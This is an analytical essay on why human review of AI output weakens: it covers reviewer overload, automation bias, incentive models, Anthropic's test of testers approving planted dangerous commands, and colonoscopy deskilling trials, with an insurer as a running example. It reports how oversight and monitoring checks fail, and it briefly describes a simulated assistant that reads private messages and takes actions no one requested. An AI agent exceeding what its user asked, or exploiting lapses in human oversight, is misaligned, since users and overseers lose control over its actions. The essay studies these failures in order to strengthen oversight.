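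Some of the best measurements come from software development, where tools log changes and reviews as people work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The company reached it in the tenth month, by which time it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

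Yet the rate at which developers reversed changes stayed flat, as did fixes after merging. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of the Catalini model, since people seem to have looked less closely at each change without any measured loss of quality. I would be cautious about this, though.

If the reversal rate stays the same while the number of changes doubles, the number of reversals also about doubles, and developers reverse only the mistakes they notice. The study also ended in the month when the company approached its target, so faults that develop slowly had little time to appear.

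Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company in July and August 2026. The median respondent reported spending six to ten hours a week on review, or 15% to 25% of a 40-hour week. Using AI for review was not correlated with less difficulty keeping up, but the most overloaded people may have been the quickest to try it, which could hide a benefit. Among those who answered a question about how their reviews had changed, 71% said they now focused more on higher-level matters such as design and intent. This fits the idea that tools take over the routine checks. Respondents also favoured having authors do more before submitting, such as going through a preliminary review. This may help reviewers a lot, but some of the work shifts to authors.

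In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of reviewers said they had more pull requests to review after AI-authored ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

Faros AI, which sells developer analytics, reports the largest increases. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes its comparison of logs from 22,000 developers between the periods when their organisations used AI least and most. Median time in review rose by 441.5%, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Faros AI's 2025 study of more than 10,000 developers had found a 91% increase in review time, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). Time in review probably includes waiting, so a fairly modest rise in reviewers' load could explain much of the fivefold increase, as in the queue with one reviewer.

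### Surveys of time spent checking AI output

Outside software, many of the figures come from companies that sell workplace technology, and these figures often combine checking with other work. Glean, which sells workplace AI, surveyed 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia who work mostly on computers. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) also reports that respondents spend 6.4 hours a week "botsitting", or making AI usable. Only 2.2 of those hours are spent supervising output, according to Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable*. Another 1.7 are spent debugging and 2.3 giving the AI context, a problem that Glean's product addresses.

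Workday, a business software company, similarly found in its report *Beyond Productivity* that employees lose nearly 40% of the time AI saves them to fixing and verifying its output, according to Tech Defused's *Workday study finds AI time savings eroded by rework and verification*. BetaNews' *Almost 40 percent of AI time savings lost to fixing low-quality output* adds that 77% of daily users review AI work at least as carefully as human work. Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed more than 1,100 American users of AI at large organisations and found that 58% spent at least three hours a week revising or redoing AI output, according to Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026). Revision takes time, but it comes after someone has noticed that the output is bad.

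Official figures suggest much smaller savings than Glean's 11 hours. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), a quarter of these workers said AI had saved them less than an hour, and another 31% said one to two hours. The two surveys covered different groups, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) describes a survey of 1,106 employed adults from a panel recruited by randomly sampling addresses. Respondents used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid only 5%. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. These figures show how much people edited the outputs, not how carefully they checked them. One person could spend an hour confirming that a contract is sound while another accepts it unread, and both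 would count towards the 66%. None of the surveys gives a time per item that could replace the insurer's six minutes, so the insurer would do better to time its own reviewers on claims that include some planted errors.

### Limiting what enters review

An institution can also limit the volume itself. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes this for patent offices, journals and similar institutions, where anyone can submit work and AI makes submitting easy. Naito defines load as the number of submissions times the reviewer time each one needs. If load grows by a fixed percentage each year while hiring adds a fixed number of reviewers, load eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity the institution has at the start.

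If an office with no spare capacity doubles its reviewers and then stops hiring, it can keep up with a load growing at 30% a year for only 2.6 years. If growth slows to 15%, it can keep up for five years. Hiring alone can keep up indefinitely only if the number of reviewers grows by the same percentage as the load.

Naito's design first estimates the work in each submission with a score based on things a computer can count, such as the claims, pages and references in a patent application. The office divides each count by the median for past applications, raises any result below 1 to 1, and multiplies the results. With equal weights, an application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The office also caps reviewers' weekly hours and moves unfinished work to the next week. Applicants who exceed the permitted score or number of submissions must contribute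 their own time to offset the extra load.

As an example, Naito imagines a waiting room. An applicant shows identification, waits, shows it again and receives a code that admits one application to review. If the base wait is two hours and the application scores eight times the threshold, the applicant waits 16 hours. AI can write 100,000 applications at almost no cost, but somebody would have to wait for each one that exceeds the limits. Naito rejects fees because a fee high enough to matter to a rich company would exclude many other people. Nobody judges the content at this stage, because AI could make the errors that review is meant to catch, and a person would use up the time that the cap protects.

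The waiting room would impose severe burdens, especially on disabled people, people who live far from an office and applicants in low-income countries, while rich applicants could hire others to wait. It also wouldn't deter submissions that are worth a lot to the applicant. If waiting costs €30 an hour and an applicant expects to gain €10,000 from an application at twice the threshold, the base wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter them. The identity checks create personal data, and many jurisdictions guarantee prompt intake. Naito proposes hardship waivers, exemptions for urgent proceedings and a legal filing date that doesn't depend on the wait, but still doesn't recommend the waiting room as it stands.

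The benefits are also uncertain, because the assumptions about how well the score works, and for how long, have no empirical basis. Across 100,000 simulated scenarios, the full design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. If applicants learned to game the score within about six years, the design did better in fewer than half of the scenarios. Even when the design works, a lot of rationing remains, because half of demand exceeds capacity in year ten of the median scenario, compared with 82% without the design.

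A limit on submissions per verified person is the more robust part of the proposal, and there is some evidence that volume per person matters. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. AI-written pull requests had a review rate a median of 8.1 percentage points lower than others, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For the people who submitted the most, the review rate fell below 30%, compared with about 80% for pull requests without detectable AI use.

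Naito's conditions don't really fit the insurer, whose claims mostly follow storms and burst pipes. It also owes its policyholders a decision, so it can't reasonably put a homeowner in a waiting room because the file is long. But it can limit its own AI. If its reviewers can properly examine 10,010 drafts a day, it can hold the rest until the next day instead of asking for faster approvals. Unlike hurried approvals, delays would give the insurer a reason to hire more reviewers, because customers would notice them and complain.

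## Why reviewers check less as AI errors become rarer

Reviewers who have enough time to check carefully may still not do so. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who examines 70 claims a day sees one or two bad drafts. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.1%, the reviewer sees one about every three weeks and approves roughly a thousand good drafts in between.

People tend to check less closely when AI errors are rare. Their attention fades because there is almost nothing to find. Checking also takes effort and almost never changes the result, so reviewers have good reason to skip it. A break may restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it won't help one who has decided that checking isn't worthwhile. Paying reviewers more for catching mistakes may motivate the second reviewer without restoring the first one's attention. It's hard for an insurer to tell which problem it has, because reviewers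 click through quickly in both cases.

### Limits of attention

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. It leads people to miss problems because the system didn't flag them (errors of omission) or to follow wrong advice (errors of commission). *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) traces the research back to reviews from 2010 and 2012, so the bias is much older than today's AI. The paper also cites a 2023 study in which incorrect AI output led radiologists to make wrong diagnoses in cases they would otherwise have got right.

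People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even without AI. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*, and it appears in airport baggage screening and radiology. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. One group sorted 12 blocks of 80 images, knowing that only 10% of the cells were cancerous. On average, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. When cancerous cells were more common, students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms.

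Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In the 10% condition, a majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than a single student did, because a majority tends to be wrong when each member is more likely wrong than right. If three reviewers each catch 40% of wrong claims independently and the majority decides, they catch only 35%. An insurer that acted on any single objection would catch 78% but raise more false alarms. The 78% figure is optimistic, because the rarity of errors biases all three reviewers in the same direction.

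The students had no feedback during the main task and no stake in the answers, so their miss rate doesn't predict how many errors experienced claims staff would miss. But the insurer's errors, at 2%, are also much rarer than one in ten.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The largest test considered here involves Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It used to ask most users for permission before each potentially risky step. In August 2026 its maker, Anthropic, replaced these requests with an automated classifier as the default for many users. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) presents an experiment in support of the change.

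The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command never ran either way.

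Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, testers caught just six, or about 5%. People are supposed to be a useful backstop because they notice what automation misses, but these testers rarely did.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue, but part of it could be reasonable inference. Someone who starts with no idea how often commands are dangerous, and then sees 50 harmless ones, might sensibly estimate a 2% chance that the next one is dangerous. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates also come from different people, and those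 who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start.

The testers weren't working on their own projects. A developer whose own files were at risk would probably look more closely, though this seems very unlikely to close the whole gap. Anthropic also sells the product, so it had an interest in the result. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests wear people out, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

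People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. The bad actions were common, the prompts described them in plain language and the session was short, all of which should make them easier to catch. But the people, the tasks and the definition of a bad action also differed between the experiments, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of rarity.

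Another of Yan's groups decided only on the ten actions that an AI model had picked out, including all seven bad ones, and blocked 53.9% of them. Showing people fewer prompts, with a larger share of them for bad actions, didn't make them stricter. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, since more than 80% in both groups approved an unrequested phone call to the airport.

### What people are asked to approve

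According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for the work. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are presumably harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. Users may often reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they spot dangers. But it suggests that the same people who approve nearly every command will read and challenge something they can understand.

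Most permission prompts give reviewers little basis for objecting. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that the usual prompt, a raw command on a single line, conveys the least information, while plans and previews of file changes convey the most. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Skipped or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports about agents and files that the paper examined. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (some involved both).

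A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit rather than trust in the AI.

For the insurer, a screen that shows "Approve refusal?" beside a claim number is similar to the one-line command. A screen that shows the policy clause, the evidence for applying it and the documents still missing would give the reviewer something to disagree with. But it would also take longer to read, so the reviewer would need a reason to read it.

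### When skipping a check is rational

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a perfectly informed person may rely too much on AI. Suppose a reviewer can accept the AI's answer or work out their own. A correct result earns them γ, a wrong one costs them β, and working it out costs λ in effort. They do best to accept the AI's answer if

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

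where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the reviewer are right. If the effort costs a tenth of what the reviewer has at stake, it pays to accept the AI's answer even when the reviewer's own would be almost ten percentage points more accurate. The stakes in this formula are the reviewer's, so a refusal that ruins a homeowner may count for very little.

In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described a *human–AI contracting paradox*, in which employers must pay people more to stay vigilant as AI errors become rarer. According to the school's publication, Knowledge at Wharton, a rational organisation may then delay adopting the better AI, drop oversight and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It may do so even where a person working with the better AI would produce the best outcome. Using AI that is predictably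 strong at some tasks and weak at others can reduce the problem, because reviewers then know where to look for errors.

Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, reach a similar result from a different assumption, that AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only a little easier. In their model careful work always succeeds, quick work succeeds with probability q, and the firm can't observe which it is getting. To make careful work worthwhile, the firm must pay, for each success, at least

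(cost of careful work − cost of quick work) / (1 − q)

Suppose careful work costs the employee 10, quick work costs 6 and q is 80%. The firm must pay 20 to get careful work. If AI reduces the costs to 9 and 2, the firm must pay 35, although both kinds of work have become easier. It may then settle for quick work and redesign the job around it, so review can become nominal without anyone intending it. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find the same kind of free-riding in finance, where better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the employee shirks.

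Employees may also be wrong about how good the AI is. In Qi and Wang's model, people who overrate the AI cut their effort too far, so over some range a better AI reduces the combined output of person and AI. People who underrate it put too much effort into each task, so better AI still helps, but more slowly.

### Why paying for accuracy doesn't work

An obvious response is to pay reviewers more when the final decision is right. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that this becomes ever more expensive as the AI improves. In their model the reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which the employer can't see. In the simplest case, the reviewer catches an AI error with probability e, and the effort costs them e²/2. The final output is then correct with probability 1 − p + pe, where p is the AI error rate. If the employer pays R for each correct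 output, the reviewer's expected gain is

R × (1 − p + pe) − e²/2

A reviewer increases effort, e, until the cost of a little more effort, also e, equals the expected pay it adds, Rp, where R is the reward for catching an error and p is the error rate. To keep e at 0.5, the employer must set R at 5 when p is 10% and at 50 when p is 1%.

| AI error rate (p) | Reward per correct output needed for e = 0.5 | Expected pay per task |
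|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 |

Effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 per task in every row. Almost all the money pays for outputs that the AI got right anyway. At p = 1%, a reviewer who approves everything unread earns 49.50 per task, and a diligent reviewer earns only 0.25 more.

Simple rewards like this one must grow in proportion to 1/p. Yin and colleagues also consider any scheme that depends only on observed accuracy, including random spot checks, bonuses for high overall scores and rewards for agreeing with colleagues. If the reviewer cares only about average pay, the cost of any such scheme must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p. This minimum cost doubles as p falls from 10% to 1%, while the simple reward rises tenfold, but it still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

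This result depends on the assumption that pay can't be negative, which rules out fines. At p = 1%, a fine of 50 per missed error would produce the same effort at an expected cost to the reviewer of only 0.25 per task. But each fine would be 400 times the cost of the effort per task, and few people would take a job on those terms.

The proof also requires one pay rule to work however small p becomes. An employer that knows p can do better by offering a prize for a flawless batch. At p = 1%, a prize of about 82 for 100 correct outputs also gives e = 0.5, and costs about 0.50 per task. But this does little to solve the problem, because the employer must then establish that all 100 outputs were right, which is what the reviewer was hired to do. At p = 0.1%, the batch has to be 1,000.

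Real reviewers also care about more than money, but some of their other motives weaken as errors become rarer too. A reviewer who wants to spare customers wrongful refusals has less reason to check carefully as p falls, because each check is less likely to prevent one. A sense of duty to check properly, whatever the odds, doesn't weaken in this way. Professions try to instil such a duty, but the model doesn't predict how well it lasts after a thousand good drafts in a row.

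### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose motivating reviewers with planted errors instead of relying on the AI's own mistakes. The employer plants errors in a share ρ of tasks and pays a bonus b for each one the reviewer corrects. In the simple case, this gives e = ρb. If 5% of tasks contain planted errors and the bonus is 10, e is 0.5 whatever p is. The expected bonus is only 0.25 per task, but the employer must also pay the reviewer's basic wage and the cost of preparing the planted tasks.

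Planted errors may help attention as well. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the ordinary images. The platform uses images with known answers for feedback and scoring, and the researchers set the share of cancerous cells among these at either 20% or 50%. People who received the 50% version missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the ordinary images. The feedback images also determined the rewards, so attention may not explain the whole effect.

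Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors, collect the bonuses and ignore everything else. Yin and colleagues argue that partial recognition only weakens the incentive, because effort on an ordinary task depends on how likely the reviewer thinks it is to be planted. If that belief falls from 5% to 4%, effort e falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The incentive disappears only if reviewers can always tell which tasks are planted. Yin and colleagues recommend reusing real AI mistakes that staff corrected in the past, because these look like the mistakes AI makes. That seems right for most claims, though an experienced reviewer might well remember a claim for an unusual house fire.

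Planting mistakes in live work takes up review time and puts customers at risk. If the insurer adds 500 planted files to its 10,000 daily claims, reviewing them at six minutes each takes 50 hours, or the working day of about seven people. At p = 2%, the planted errors would outnumber the 200 real ones. When a reviewer misses a planted error, the insurer must withdraw it before it triggers a letter or payment. If it doesn't, a customer suffers from a mistake the insurer made on purpose. Using copies of closed claims under invented names reduces this risk, but the insurer still has to keep them out of its payment system.

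The insurer also has to design the bonus to reward correct decisions rather than objections, because a reviewer who objects to every draft catches every planted error. Holstein and colleagues show how easily a poorly targeted bonus can go wrong. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with AI advice. A control group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second group earned 3p, plus another 3p if they chose to solve the image themselves and got it right. A third group could earn a 6p bonus on top of the 3p, but only for images on which the AI had low confidence.

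Both bonuses reduced the share of images on which people simply accepted the AI's answer, from 50.5% to 13.0% with the flat bonus and 19.9% with the targeted one. But people with the flat bonus often chose to "solve" an image and then gave the AI's answer. Their answers matched the AI's in 45% of cases, compared with 17% in the control group, and some participants said they did this for the money. Overall accuracy fell slightly from 64.3% to 63.2% with the flat bonus, but rose to 65.3% with the targeted one. On the images where people tend to outperform the AI, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. The targeted group also reported a higher mental workload and finished fewer images.

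Yin and colleagues' paper includes no comparable test with people. Their experiments use real survey and protein data, but the reviewers are simulated and respond to bonuses as the model assumes. The method still beat the alternatives when the simulated reviewers responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as assumed, which is somewhat reassuring.

An insurer that has doubts about the bonus can plant errors only to measure how many its reviewers catch, as Anthropic's experiment in effect did. Measurement requires far fewer planted errors than the bonus does. Four hundred, spread over several months, would be enough to estimate a catch rate of 75% to within about four percentage points.

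### Small differences in checking ability

Reviewers won't all respond to rarer errors in the same way. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model an employee who decides how much work to delegate to AI and how hard to check it. The employee does everything by hand, delegates everything and checks it, or delegates everything without checking. The benefit of delegating is proportional to the amount delegated, so the employee delegates everything once the benefit becomes positive. A tiny difference in checking ability can therefore move someone between these outcomes.

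In the paper's example, an employee gets 75% of tasks right by hand and the AI gets 65%. Success is worth 14 units more to the employee than failure. An employee who spends one unit of effort on a task by hand will do all the work themselves if their checking ability is just below a certain level. Just above that level, they delegate everything and catch about 35% of the AI's errors, and their success rate falls from 75% to about 74%. A slight improvement in checking ability therefore saves the employee effort but leaves the employer worse off, because the employer has more at stake and bears only part of the burden of that effort.

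Better AI can also lead some employees to stop checking altogether. With the same example numbers, an employee who delegates will check only if their checking ability exceeds a threshold inversely proportional to the AI error rate. As that rate falls from 35% to 2%, the threshold rises about seventeenfold. An insurer might therefore see careful reviewers carry on much as before while others stop checking, and an average catch rate would hide the difference.

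The sharp jump between working by hand and delegating is partly due to the model's simplicity. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises at an increasing rate with delegation, some employees delegate only part of their work and the transition becomes smoother. They also find that more people check when the employer can observe checking and rewards it directly. Holstein's flat bonus suggests that employers need to be careful about what they count as observing it.

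Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to real data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got 17 cases right alone and 15 with AI, and took about a third less time with AI. The AI alone got 14 right. A difference of two cases is too small to prove anything, but the results fit the risk the model describes.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard evidence on this question. It is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, where g measures the difference in standard deviations). Combinations did worse than the better of the two in tasks that involved making decisions, and their results were significantly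 better in tasks that involved creating content than in decision tasks. They outperformed the better of the two when that was the person, but not when it was the AI, where they did worse.

These results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI's abilities, because almost all the experiments used systems far weaker than those of 2026. The last finding may matter more now, since AI outperforms people at many more tasks. But the meta-analysis doesn't establish that human review is useless. Most of the experiments gave people advice on ordinary decisions rather than asking them to find rare errors, and few varied people's incentives to think for themselves. Those incentives seem to matter, since Holstein's targeted bonus helped on the images where people had something to add.

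The result also depends on whether testers can overrule the classifier. If the classifier and the tester could each block a command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. If testers could have overruled the classifier, and had approved the same commands as they did in the experiment, they would have stopped only 143, though a warning from the classifier would surely have changed some of their decisions.

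## Domain expertise and the evidence that AI use erodes it

Reviewers with plenty of time and a good reason to check will still miss errors they don't know how to recognise. The domain expertise they need has several parts. A claims handler with all of them can settle a burst-pipe claim without AI (fallback skill) and can spot what is wrong with a settlement somebody else wrote. They also have tacit knowledge of unusual cases, which they can use but would struggle to write down, such as a sense that a stain looks too old for the leak that supposedly caused it. If they work with AI, they learn its weak points, for example that it often misreads handwritten invoices.

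AI use could weaken one skill and leave another intact, or even strengthen it. Someone who reads AI drafts all day gets no practice at writing settlements but a lot of practice at spotting misread invoices. So people who do worse without AI have not necessarily become worse at overseeing it.

### Whether a checker must be able to do the work

The hard case is someone who can no longer do the task but can still spot errors in it. A surgeon whose hands now shake can't operate, but may see at once that a colleague is cutting in the wrong place. A senior claims handler who hasn't written a repair estimate for five years might need all morning to write one, but still notice within a minute that the AI's estimate leaves out the cost of drying the walls. If the insurer only wants someone to catch mistakes, this person may be an excellent reviewer.

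How far this goes depends on what the AI produces. Medical imaging software often marks a spot, and the doctor can check it by looking there. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) contrasts this with a diagnosis written by a language model, which takes much the same reasoning to check as to work out independently. Sánchez presents this as part of an untested hypothesis, but it seems right for many insurance claims. To notice that a refusal ignores an exception in the policy, a reviewer has to know the exception and think of applying it, which is most of the work of settling the claim.

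Oversight seems to require the knowledge behind the work more than the ability to produce it quickly or fluently. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) makes a similar distinction between programming skills. Someone who oversees AI-written code has to find errors, read code and understand the concepts behind it, but mostly doesn't need to remember exact syntax.

There are two complications. First, when the AI can't handle a case, somebody has to do the work, and a person who can only criticise drafts isn't much help. Second, the surgeon learned to recognise a bad cut by making thousands of good ones. Experienced people may be able to check work they no longer do, but that doesn't show that newcomers could learn to check it without having done it. Bainbridge had the same worry about plants where the people monitoring the process had all once controlled it manually.

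### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

A workforce can lose its expertise (deskilling), never acquire it (never-skilling) or learn the wrong lessons (mis-skilling). *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* attributes deskilling to a lack of independent practice once automation takes over. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* describes never-skilling as a danger for early-career doctors who rely too much on AI. *Ontological deskilling* describes a mechanism that could cause both deskilling and never-skilling, in which people don't get to repeat a task, have their mistakes corrected and consolidate what they learned.

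*Mis-skilling* means learning the AI's mistakes as if they were good practice. If the AI's drafts regularly leave out the subfloor, a newcomer who has read 5,000 of them may conclude that burst-pipe claims don't cover subfloors. This can be worse than never-skilling, because a reviewer who knows they lack experience might ask a colleague, while one who has learned the wrong rule will confidently approve drafts that need correcting.

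Researchers can detect deskilling by testing how well people work without AI before and after a period of using it, and never-skilling by comparing people who learn with AI to people who learn without it. To detect mis-skilling, they would have to check whether people repeat an AI's particular errors when working alone. None of the experiments described in this section included that check.

All three differ from automation bias, which affects people while they can see the AI's advice. A reviewer may accept a wrong AI draft but still judge the same kind of claim correctly when later working without AI.

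### The dispute over colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of how well endoscopists search is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

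Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with examinations done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

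The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and only four endoscopists improved. But the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

In a before-and-after comparison, other changes over the same period can look like effects of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors may have found less because they were busier or more tired. Osmani also doubted that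 such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which could strongly affect detection. It is also unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly assigned to go without it.

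The patients' ages are another problem. The median fell from 62 to 59, and the endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from the rest, so it would miss a shift from, say, people in their fifties to people in their thirties.

The results for examinations with AI raise further doubts. In the second period, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of these examinations (186 of 734), below the 28.4% they had achieved before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. If unaided skill had fallen and nothing else had changed, the rate with AI should probably have been above the old level. A change in patients or workload would more naturally lower the rates both with and without AI,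 although the shortfall with AI wasn't statistically significant.

Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same numbers. They suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because using AI may already have weakened the skills of the doctors in the comparison groups. As Zhou notes, this is hard to support without knowing whether those doctors had used AI.

Even if the drop was real, "deskilling" may be the wrong name for it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and give more attention to others, such as viewing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. The letter writers consider this unsafe only if the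 hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. In its reply to this and other letters, the Polish team described its own work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for proper trials.

In another observational study, by contrast, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed endoscopists who worked both with and without AI for three years, and found that their detection without it didn't decline. Those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, while the learning curves of the others didn't change significantly. But people can improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, as Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

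The patients in Okumura's study also differed in ways the researchers hadn't measured. The endoscopists found invasive cancer in 1.8% of cases without AI and 0.7% of cases with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team attributes this gap mainly to such differences rather than to a failure of the software. That is probably correct, but unmeasured differences could also affect the finding that skills held up.

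### A trial that took the AI away

Pedersen and colleagues planned their Norwegian trial in advance. Seven less experienced endoscopists, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six experienced ones worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They carried out 5,013 examinations from November 2021 to June 2025. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This measure is easier to record than the adenoma detection rate because it doesn't require a laboratory result, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

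| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced group while they were using it. Neither group's detection without AI changed significantly between the first phase and the last. In the less experienced group, most of the apparent improvement disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the endoscopists, because those with the lowest rates at the start did few examinations in the last phase. Individual results varied widely. Three of the six experienced endoscopists did better at the end and three did worse.

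This is better evidence than a comparison of two three-month periods, but it doesn't rule out a substantial loss. The odds ratio compares the odds of finding a polyp after AI with the odds before, and its confidence interval for the experienced group ran from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, detection would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. Three of the less experienced endoscopists did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase.

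The trial also had no group that worked without AI throughout. Trainees might have improved over those months without AI, so it could have held back their learning even though their detection rate did not change. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies, which makes this less of a concern for the more practised trainees.

The Polish and Norwegian papers share an author, Yuichi Mori, and their results could both be right. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who had stopped using it and averaged their results over the months that followed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a temporary lapse in searching habits could have lowered detection in the Polish study but had little effect on the Norwegian average.

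The Polish conditions are more relevant to an insurer, because if the AI fails, staff have to take over that day, without several months of practice first. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, perhaps because some of them disliked it and paid it little attention. People are unlikely to lose a skill to a tool they don't rely on, so the Norwegian result may not apply to staff who rely on AI heavily.

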